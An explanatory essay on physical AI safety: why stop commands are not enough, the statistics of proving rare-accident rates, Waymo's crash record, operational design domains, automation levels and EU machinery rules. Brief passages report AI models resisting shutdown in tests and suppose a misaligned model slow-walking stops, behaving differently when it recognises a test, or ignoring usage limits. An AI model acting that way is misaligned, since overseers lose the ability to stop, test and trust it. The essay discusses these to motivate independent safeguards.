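A machine can obey a command to stop and still injure someone, because the command leaves open where the machine should stop, how quickly, and whether it should keep its power. The San Francisco robotaxi dragged the woman while carrying out a manoeuvre meant to bring it to a safer stop. Discussions of AI alignment often concern whether a system will accept a command to stop, but the robotaxi was not resisting one.

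In tests, AI models controlling robots have sometimes resisted being shut down. This matters less for a welding arm, because a switch can cut the power whatever the model does. A drone or a two-legged robot needs working control to land or crouch, so its operators must trust whatever provides that control. Engineers can give the job to a small separate controller with a fixed landing routine instead of the AI model, or change the machine so that cutting its power is safe, as Dexmate did with its wheeled base.

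A separate controller still needs information about the machine's surroundings if it has to choose between several ways of stopping. Amit Goel of Nvidia, a chip designer that has announced a safety system for humanoids, said in the Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to communicate often. That could help the safety system choose a better stop, but it also exposes it to the main software's mistakes. Cruise's collision detector chose the wrong response because it relied on faulty object tracking.

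When the AI model chooses how to stop, operators have to trust its judgement as well as its obedience. A misaligned model could obey every stop command and still delay stopping by always choosing the slowest permitted stop. Engineers can limit how far and for how long a machine may move after the command, but no single limit suits every situation. Twenty feet was much too far for a car to move with a person underneath it, but a car may need more than that to leave a motorway lane.

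## What testing can show about rare accidents

Before trusting a model to control a machine, operators will want to watch it work. A long run without an accident is encouraging, but how much it proves depends on how rare the accident is supposed to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot carries 50 mugs of hot tea across a room, one at a time, and spills none. If every trip has the same chance *p* of a spill, and no trip affects another, the chance of *n* clean trips in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A robot that spills one mug in 100 on average has a 61% chance of 50 clean trips, so it would probably pass this test.

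By convention, statisticians set the upper limit at the value of *p* for which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost the same as −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. For 50 trips the limit is 6% (5.8% without the approximation), or one spill in about 17 trips. A robot with a higher rate would spill something in at least 95% of such tests, but this does not mean that the tested robot's true rate has a 95% chance of being below 6%.

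A stricter limit takes proportionally more trials to verify. In the invented example of an arm that could crush a hand, the highest acceptable chance of a harmful error was 1 in 200,000 per task. Showing that the arm meets this limit takes 600,000 tasks without a harmful error, or nearly 14 months of testing at one task a minute, day and night.

### From trials to miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. Traffic crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Treating each mile as a trial gives

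3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A company whose cars drive about 275 million miles without a death can claim with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. RAND estimates that a hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Smith (2018) quotes this estimate in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to other safety engineers written four days after the Uber crash in Tempe.

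Driving 275 million miles without a death is a hard test to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of completing it without one. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and if two occur, it rises to 578 million.

Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving. Suppose the cars are 20% safer than human drivers. Over 5 billion miles, we would expect about 55 deaths with human drivers and about 44 with the cars. The difference is 11, but a count that averages 44 typically varies by about 7 (the square root of 44) through chance. If the cars' count is 44 or lower, which happens about half the time, the difference is just large enough to rule out chance at the 95% level. To have an 80% chance of showing the improvement, the cars would need to drive about 11 billion miles. The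 distance needed is proportional to (1 − *d*)/*d*², where *d* is the improvement, so showing a 50% improvement takes only a tenth as many miles as showing a 20% improvement.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes the figure of 5 billion miles to RAND. It objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all used a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy matters little for 44 deaths but a lot for the first ten, where exact limits like those above for one and two deaths are better.

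Less severe harm is easier to measure because it is more common. Americans reported 77 traffic injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, about 70 times the number of deaths, so a fleet could show that it matches the human injury rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury.

### One failure in a billion hours

Software researchers faced this problem long before robotaxis. Designers of aircraft controls aim for about one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one machine or 342 years for a thousand.

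NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot quantify the reliability of such software. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, still need too much testing.

Designers also hoped to avoid long tests by having separate teams write the same program and running the versions side by side. If each version fails in one hour out of 100,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if just 1% of the failures affect both versions, perhaps because both teams misread the same requirement, both fail once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low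 rates. Testing that assumption would require the same long tests the designers hoped to avoid.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion about testing in the same year. IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

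Some robots may need only modest levels of reliability. A thousand robots running continuously for a year accumulate 8.8 million hours. If their protective stops never failed dangerously in that time, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 3.4 per 10 million hours, within the range for PL d, the performance level ISO 10218 requires by default. This limit holds only if someone would have noticed any dangerous failure and the software stayed the same all year. To show much lower rates, designers need other evidence, such as tests of each part of a simple, separate stop.

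### What Waymo's miles have shown

Waymo's latest release covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The cars drove those miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, up to the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark, the number that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

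| Crashes with | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson limits, which are standard for counts of rare events, and do not account for uncertainty in the human benchmark. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because there were only three such crashes. Waymo might have had one or eight by chance without driving any differently.

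The result has been steady as the miles have increased. In March, Waymo (2026) reported a 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 170 million miles. In its June release, the reduction was 94% over 220 million miles.

Results for single cities need more care. Waymo's dashboard shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had none. But human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove there, and a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have about a 15% chance of having none. Having none in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, is strong evidence that Waymo is safer.

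### Is the comparison fair?

When judging a crash record, the choice of benchmark matters as much as the number of miles driven. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months. That count isn't directly comparable with human crash counts, because Waymo must report any contact with a person, vehicle or object, while human drivers often report nothing. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions.

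Waymo therefore focuses on injuries and airbag deployments. It takes its data on human crashes from police records in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32% are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments. It also cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

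The average driver is also an easy standard to beat, because the average includes drunk and distracted people in old cars. Infobae reports that some critics think the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Insurance data are partial evidence against this. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers generally and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Newer cars explain little of the gap in that study, but it did not compare Waymo specifically with sober and attentive drivers.

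Driverless cars injure fewer people per crash partly because many are empty when they crash, which is not evidence of better driving. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found nobody aboard in 52% of crashes involving driverless cars from several companies. Among crashes serious enough to meet Jang's threshold, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with passengers, so empty seats accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars are 95% below the benchmark.

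Waymo's staff wrote most of the peer-reviewed papers behind these methods. The company publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so others can repeat the calculation, but they still depend on reports that operators write. Jang used a language model to read operators' crash descriptions. In 26 of the crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model identified this in only seven.

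The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, its researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes and picked out those a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Eric Teoh, who wrote the study, considers it fair to say that Waymo's cars crash less than humans where they operate.

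Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, its crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag notes that it had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the study's overall human rate, about two crashes would be expected over that distance, so the Austin result is as uninformative as the perfect record in Atlanta.

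IIHS's figure of 68% and Waymo's 82% are compatible because they cover different periods and kinds of crash. Together they are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than average drivers on the roads where they have driven. They do not show this for other companies. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other operator had published enough mileage. IIHS president David Harkey also warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

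### Deaths

At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, Waymo's distance corresponds to

271.3 million × 1.09 ÷ 100 million ≈ 3 deaths

If nobody had died, the upper limit on Waymo's rate would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. With one death the limit would be 1.75, and with two it would be 2.32. Even a record with no deaths over this distance therefore could not show at the 95% level that Waymo's cars kill less often than the national average. Waymo agrees that it has not yet driven enough to make a claim about deaths. Its dashboard does not count deaths separately, but any fatal crashes would be among the three crashes with serious injury or death.

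The national rate is only a rough benchmark. It dates from 2013 and includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's analysis covers city streets. It is also based on the number of people killed, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes. This difference can mislead because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes per million miles driven, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fair comparison for deaths would need the local rate at which vehicles are involved in fatal crashes.

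Testing may still support a claim about deaths soon if the benefit is large. Cars that cut deaths by 80% would have a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo covers more than 4 million miles a week. Showing a small improvement would require the billions of miles in the earlier calculation.

### When the trials are not alike

All these limits depend on treating each mile or trip as a repeat of the same experiment, which is no longer true once the software changes. Waymo combines the miles from every version it has used without a human driver, because separating them would leave too few for each version. Its March 2026 data release covered just over 170 million miles, so more than a third of the current total has been added since then.

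Suppose Waymo issued a new version of its driving software every two months. At 4 million miles a week, each version would cover about 35 million miles before the next replaced it. Over that distance, human drivers would on average have about 130 injury crashes, including about seven with serious injuries, and 0.4 deaths. Waymo could tell fairly soon whether a version had made injuries more common, but it would replace that version long before it could tell whether it had changed the rate of deaths.

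Miles driven before an update remain relevant if the update changed little, but mileage alone cannot show how much it changed. A one-line correction can introduce a fault, and retraining a large model can alter its behaviour in situations where nobody intended a change. Waymo therefore relies on tests before release and a safety case, rather than crash statistics, to decide whether a new version is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

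Test results may not carry over to new conditions, even when the software stays the same. Waymo's cities have little snow, and its published comparison leaves out freeways. Similarly, fifty trips across a tidy room show little about how the robot with the tea would do in a room with a dog. Trials show even less if the model can recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere, because they are then not a sample of its ordinary use.

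Failures also have to be independent. Imagine that the robot made its 50 trips in five batches of ten, each with one kind of mug, and that outcomes within a batch were similar, with a correlation of 0.5. Survey statisticians use a formula for such clustered samples:

effective number of trials = 50 ÷ (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 9

The upper limit on the spill rate is then closer to 30% than to 6%.

A fleet that runs one model has this problem on a much larger scale, because all its cars share the same blind spots, while human drivers make different mistakes and rarely all share one. Infobae puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 vehicles. Suppose each had a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous failure on any given day. If the failures were independent, one car would fail about every eight months. If a single trigger made all the cars fail together, this would happen about once in 2,700 years, but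 4,000 cars would then fail on the same day, and ambulances could not reach thousands of crashes. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but several years of testing would almost certainly reveal nothing about the shared fault.

A faulty update, a mapping error or unusual weather might make many cars with the same software fail together. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta after its cars had trouble with floods, according to a Claims Journal headline. Because the cars share software, a thousand of them coping with one flood is closer to one trial than to a thousand. Even ten floods without trouble would leave an upper limit of 26%, at 95% confidence, on the chance of failure in the next. Shared software also allows one correction to remove a fault from every car, but somebody has to find the fault first, and a correction sent to all the cars at once can spread a new one.

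### Getting evidence sooner

Simulation lets developers test a new version of the software without waiting for it to accumulate miles on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging about dangers that human drivers already face, but reconstructing human crashes cannot reveal crashes peculiar to the machine, such as those that follow when software loses track of a pedestrian it has just hit.

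Researchers can look for such failures by simulating ordinary traffic and making dangerous events more common. To keep the estimated crash rate correct, they then give each crash a smaller weight:

weight = real frequency of the event ÷ simulated frequency

A simulator can make dangerous events more frequent than they are on real roads, then count each resulting crash for proportionally less. If drivers cut in dangerously once in 10,000 miles on real roads but once in 10 miles in the simulator, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) claim in *TeraSim* that their simulator estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster this way. That would reduce 275 million miles of testing to between 2,750 and 275,000.

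In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They estimated about one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also exposed a fault that made the car stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, which the developers then fixed. However, the result is a weak test of the method's accuracy for very safe systems, because a few thousand miles of ordinary simulation would also reveal such a high crash rate. The accuracy of the weights also depends on the traffic model, and reweighting cannot add something that real cyclists occasionally do if simulated cyclists never do it.

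Developers can also count near misses, which happen much more often than crashes. A common measure is time to collision, the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. If a car is 10 metres behind another and gaining on it at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is two seconds. Counting near misses can help developers detect a bad update within days. It is harder to estimate deaths from these counts, because the ratio of near misses to deaths may differ between human drivers and machines.

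Waymo's crashes show how hard it is to predict serious crashes from less serious ones. In its benchmark for human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or a death. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. The estimate was too high for Waymo, but it could be too low for a machine that has few minor crashes and a larger share of deadly ones. Near-miss counts from a machine's own sensors are also incomplete, since a car that fails to detect a pedestrian will not record how narrowly it missed her.

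Bayesian methods combine test results with earlier evidence, such as the record of a previous version. Someone begins with a probability for each possible failure rate and revises these probabilities as results arrive. For a person who starts with no preference among rates, the chance of *m* more miles without a death after *n* death-free miles is

*n* ÷ (*n* + *m*)

After 275 million miles without a death, the chance of another 275 million without one is only one half. Good earlier evidence can raise that chance. If engineers judged that half of an old version's 275 million death-free miles still applied to its successor, they could count about 137 million miles toward the new version's record on its first day.

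Engineers' starting beliefs about a failure rate can determine what they conclude from a test. Suppose they think that a controller fails dangerously either once in 100,000 hours or once in a billion. A million hours without a failure almost rules out the worse rate, so they conclude that the true rate is one in a billion. But a controller that fails once in 10 million hours would have a 90% chance of passing the same test. The test hardly distinguishes between that rate and one in a billion, so the engineers are confident in the lower rate only because they didn't consider the higher one.

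## Operational design domains and levels of automation

An operational design domain (ODD) specifies in advance the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a developer has designed an automated system to work. A claim that a system is safe within its ODD doesn't cover how it behaves elsewhere. Waymo's crash record is similarly limited to the conditions in which its cars have driven, which include little snow.

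### Who drives and who takes over

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels. Most of the levels differ in who drives while the automation is on and who takes over when something fails or the car leaves its operational design domain (ODD).

| Level | Who drives | Who takes over | Example |
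|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Car with warnings and emergency braking only |
| 1 | Person, with help on steering or speed | Person | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Person, with help on both | Person | Cruise control combined with lane centring |
| 3 | System, within its ODD | Person, when the system asks | Traffic-jam feature that lets the driver look away |
| 4 | System, within its ODD | System | Robotaxi |
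| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | None yet |

Someone using a Level 2 feature may hardly touch the wheel, but she still counts as the driver because she has to watch the road and correct the car. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in that Level 5 has no restricted operational design domain. According to SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’*, the line between Levels 3 and 4 needed more explanation, and the 2021 revision added some.

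The levels of automation describe only how driving work is divided between the person and the system, though people often take a higher level to mean a safer or more capable car. A shuttle that circles one campus at 10 mph with nobody aboard to help is Level 4. A car may handle far more roads and still be Level 2 because a person has to supervise it.

The levels also don't account for much of what protects people. J3016 allows crash-avoidance features in cars at any level, including the kind of automatic emergency braking that Uber switched off in its Tempe test car. The standard assigns a level by what the developer intends the finished product to do, so a prototype can count as Level 4 even if a test driver still has to watch it constantly. Level 3 may even be harder to make safe than Level 4 on the same road, because people who have stopped watching need seconds to take over.

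### Writing, monitoring and leaving an ODD

The California DMV, the state's motor vehicle department, requires companies that want to deploy driverless cars to identify the ODD and describe common conditions in which the cars could not operate. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) sets out the version that the department approved in November 2025:

- Roads: freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways.
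- Speed: all speed limits.
- Weather: all rain and fog, but no driverless operation when snow or ice widely covers the road.
- Time: day and night.
- Area: the parts of California marked on a map.

Apart from the map and the rule on snow and ice, Waymo's approved ODD excludes very little. Waymo can impose tighter limits on some or all of its cars, for example at certain hours or around certain road features, so the limits in force on a given day may be much narrower than the approved ODD.

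A car can easily check its location against a boundary on a map, but the boundary is a poor guide to how difficult the driving is. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, points out that downtown Phoenix has more in common with downtown Austin than with its own suburbs. When a company adds a city to its ODD, its record elsewhere is useful evidence only to the extent that the streets are similar.

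Other attributes need continuous monitoring. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, recommend that designers specify five things for each condition they monitor: the assumption at stake, the signal that tests it, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the problem. The deadline matters because a monitor that notices a problem too late is useless. To stop before reaching a hazard, a vehicle must detect it at a distance of at least

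*v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*)

where *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time and *a* its braking. A car travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second) that reacts in half a second and brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 155 metres. If fog cuts its view to 100 metres, it has to slow to about 50 mph or brake harder. Waymo's cars tend to drive more slowly as fog thickens.

If a Waymo car meets conditions outside its limits, its software should bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop. Cruise's robotaxi was attempting such a stop when it dragged a pedestrian. If a trained driver is aboard a Waymo car, the system also alerts the driver, who may take over and continue the trip.

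### Closed lanes on the freeway

In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for road works. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists six such events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, in which the cars drove past signs announcing that the ramps were closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, but on 18 May seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone that month, recalled in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that the car sped up despite the signs, the lights and police in the distance.

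Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. Updated software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

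Closed-lane incidents continued after the update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Waymo then withdrew them from freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that the company was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall.

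Without the number of freeway miles driven before and after June, these counts cannot show whether the update made such incidents rarer. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, so its low crash rates do not reflect them, although the DMV considered the cars an imminent hazard to people working in the closed lanes.

The cars in California were still within their ODD as written, which includes freeways at all speed limits and does not mention road works. A monitor that checked only the listed attributes would not have flagged a car driving between the cones. A more detailed ODD could have excluded closed lanes, but the car would still have had to recognise one.

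An automated car must also respond safely to the dangerous conditions it recognises. On 20 April an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away, and crews recovered it from a creek four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

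Waymo responded the same day by using its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from more places and times with a high risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May. A company or regulator can narrow an ODD, as the DMV did in November, much faster than the company can correct its software. This is a strong practical reason to have an ODD, even an imperfect one.

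### A hospital robot and a home robot

The same method works for a robot that carries supplies around a hospital. Here is a short ODD with invented figures.

| Attribute | Limit | Sign of a breach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Carry linen, meals and sealed supplies between 12 listed stations | Request for anything else | Refuse |
| Place | Mapped corridors and two lifts, but no operating theatres or intensive care | Position uncertain by more than 20 cm | Stop by the wall and call a porter |
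| Speed | 1 metre per second, or 0.3 within 2 metres of a person | Wheel sensors register more | A separate circuit applies the brakes |
| Load | 50 kg in locked drawers, with no drugs, blood or gas cylinders | Excess weight or an open drawer | Stay at the station |
| Floor | Dry and nearly level | Wheels slip or the robot tilts | Stop and call a porter |
| People | Anyone, provided there is room to pass | No clear path for 30 seconds | Take another route |
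| Building | Normal power and no fire alarm | Signal from the building's systems | Park in a marked bay, clear of fire doors |

Simple sensors can check most of these limits. At 1 metre per second, with the same half-second reaction time as the car and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs only a metre to stop. One limit depends on the staff, because the robot cannot detect whether a nurse has put morphine in a drawer. The fire-alarm rule exists because a robot that stopped where it was might block an evacuation.

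Suppose a family buys a robot and tells it to "help around the house". The same headings still work for place, speed and load, because the developer can map the rooms, cap the speed at half a metre per second and limit the load to five kilograms.

An ODD for a household robot is hard to write because the tasks, objects and people are all open-ended. Helping might mean emptying the dishwasher, feeding the cat, throwing out old food or bringing a grandfather his tablets, and the family will think of other jobs later. A jar on the shelf may contain flour or someone's ashes. The people include residents, a toddler, a guest with a nut allergy and a stranger at the door, and the ODD would have to state whose instructions the robot may follow.

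Suppose the developer listed 30 chores, 300 kinds of object and 10 kinds of person anyway. That makes 90,000 combinations. By the rule of three, showing that the robot makes a harmful mistake in fewer than 1% of attempts takes about 300 trials without such a mistake for each combination, or 27 million in all. At one trial a minute, this would take 51 years.

The calculation is too pessimistic, since many combinations are absurd and others are so similar that one test covers them all. But somebody has to know which combinations are similar enough to share a test. A glass of water and a glass of white spirit look alike to a camera, but confusing them could poison a child who has asked for a drink.

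Yang and colleagues reject broad labels such as "indoor operation" because they leave out details that affect the risk. "Household tasks" is too broad for the same reason. An ODD for a robot also has to cover its tools and the ways it may touch things, since tests with one gripper do not show that another is safe.

Roads are unpredictable too, and Li and colleagues accept that nobody can list every situation a vehicle might meet. Cars can still have a useful ODD because their task stays the same, whereas the home robot's task changes with every instruction. A robotaxi's task is to take people from one place to another without hitting anything. It drives on roads built to common rules, and it can usually stop.

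The home robot also has trouble detecting when it has left its ODD. The hospital robot can detect this from a slipping wheel or an alarm signal alone. To recognise that fetching tablets is outside its permitted work, the home robot must interpret the request correctly and identify the tablets. If the model that plans its actions also checks whether they are permitted, one misinterpretation can cause both the mistake and the failure to detect it.

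A developer could instead approve only a few chores, such as folding laundry and picking toys off the floor. The robot would then have a clear ODD, but it could not do most of what the family wanted it to do.

### Grading robots and AI agents

Several proposals adapt these ideas to systems other than cars, though they grade different things. AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, uses levels G1 to G5 for capability, from basic automation to a single model that controls the whole robot. Yang and colleagues instead grade how well the evidence supports a claim that a robot is trustworthy:

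- T0: there is no adequate evidence, however impressive the demonstration.
- T1: the robot performs narrow, largely fixed actions under independent physical limits, with constant human supervision.
- T2: it chooses or combines tested skills, but still depends on timely human help.
- T3: it completes whole tasks in tested conditions and notices when it should stop or ask for help.
- T4: it handles several tasks and a defined set of failures without immediate human help.
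- T5: its operators can keep the claim justified as the robot, its tasks and its surroundings change.

A level applies to one robot doing stated tasks in a stated setting, so the same machine can be at T3 in a warehouse and T0 in a kitchen. The level can be no higher than the weakest safety-critical part of the evidence supports. A robot with a very general model may be limited to T1 or T2 for lack of monitoring, while a simple industrial machine may reach T4 within tight limits.

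Unlike SAE's levels, which are often misread as safety ratings, higher T-levels do require better evidence of safety. But Yang and colleagues leave the numerical thresholds to future standards for each field, so for now two assessors could grade the same robot differently. The names of the levels are also easy to confuse with SAE's, because T3 is "conditionally" trustworthy and T4 "highly" trustworthy, while SAE uses "conditional" and "high" to describe driving automation, which is a different property.

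For software agents, K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed five levels in 2025 based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work, while an observer can do little more than watch and press an emergency stop. As in J3016, the level is a design choice, so a developer can make a very capable agent ask for approval at every step or let a poor one run unattended.

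Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued in 2023 that general-purpose AI needs ODDs as well. Without a stated use, a model has so many possible applications that nobody can assess all its hazards. A hospital might approve a language model only for summarising adult patients' discharge letters in English, with a doctor checking each summary. Assessors could then look for errors such as a missing allergy or a wrong dose. Her proposal sets the limits on use that assessors need before any of these grades can mean much.

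### Enforcing the boundary

Specifying an ODD does not ensure that a machine stays within it. In draft rules, the California DMV (2025) proposed requiring manufacturers to certify that their vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves in areas outside the ODD. This is practical for a boundary on a map, but much harder for a closed lane, which the car has to recognise, and harder still for a rule such as "do not handle anything of sentimental value".

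Monitors also miss some exits from the ODD. If the hospital robot makes 200 trips a day and leaves its ODD on one trip in 100, and its monitor fails to detect 5% of those exits, the robot will keep working outside its ODD about once every ten days.

General-purpose models are also harder to keep within an ODD, because they may be able to do tasks outside it. A car's ODD often excludes conditions the car cannot handle, such as snow. The hospital's language model could draft a prescription, and might do it well, but its ODD excludes this because the model is not permitted to. An instruction to stay within the permitted task works only if the model complies. A user may persuade it not to, and a misaligned model might ignore the instruction without being persuaded.

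The best reply to all three objections is to enforce some limits independently of the model, as fences and protective stops do. A separate controller can cap a home robot's speed and force, locked doors can keep it out of some rooms, and the developer can leave out tools such as knives. Capping a 40-kilogram robot's speed at half a metre per second instead of 2 metres per second cuts the most kinetic energy it can bring to a collision from 80 joules to 5.

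Such limits cap the severity of many kinds of harm, but they are less effective against harm that needs neither speed nor force. A slow, gentle robot can still leave a toy on the stairs or give a biscuit containing nuts to a guest who is allergic to them. The family could forbid the robot to handle food, but then it could not clear the table.

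## Machines that change after approval

An inspector who approves a robot's protective stop expects the factory to keep using the stop she inspected. That is reasonable for a stop made of a laser scanner and a switch, which change little except through wear, but a stop that depends on a learned model may change every month. Perlo and colleagues consider current robot rules ill-suited to machines that keep learning, because continuous learning undermines the usual testing and assurance methods.

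A person-detector is a model that examines camera images and stops a machine when somebody comes too close. Even if its maker never changes the approved model, its surroundings may change. If the factory replaces its orange overalls with dark ones, for example, the same model may miss more people.

The maker might instead retrain the model in batches, say once a month, and send the same new version to every customer. After the first update, the detector in use is no longer the approved one, and the old test results apply only as far as the two versions behave alike. But each version has a number and stays the same until the next update, and the maker can test it before release.

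A detector that learns while in use has no final version to test. Detectors that were identical when they left the factory could each behave differently a month later. If workers keep overriding false alarms and the detector treats each override as a correction, it could also learn to ignore people in the places where workers usually stand.

### European machinery law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. As of December 2026, it is in force, but its safety requirements do not apply yet. It covers factory robots but generally not motor vehicles.

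The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that need third-party assessment. Two of them cover safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", one for components sold separately and the other for systems built into a machine. Ordinary devices for detecting people are on a different list, and their makers can assess them themselves if they follow suitable harmonised standards. Whether a detector needs third-party assessment can therefore depend on whether it is "self-evolving", a term the regulation does not define.

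A detector that learns in use is clearly "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that the term also covers models that no longer learn, because they evolved during training and are just as unpredictable. The wording suggests a narrower meaning, since "using machine learning" would have been enough if every learned model were self-evolving. But the regulation also treats uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks as a reason for third-party assessment, and this reason applies to frozen models too. Monthly retraining is a borderline case, because the maker, not the machine, changes the model. A cautious maker would plan for third-party assessment.

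The regulation has a separate term, "substantial modification", for changes after sale that make someone responsible for the machine as if they had manufactured it. To qualify, a change must affect safety in a way the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength. Planned monthly retraining would therefore not normally count, even if one version was worse than the last. The manufacturer would still have to correct an unsafe product.

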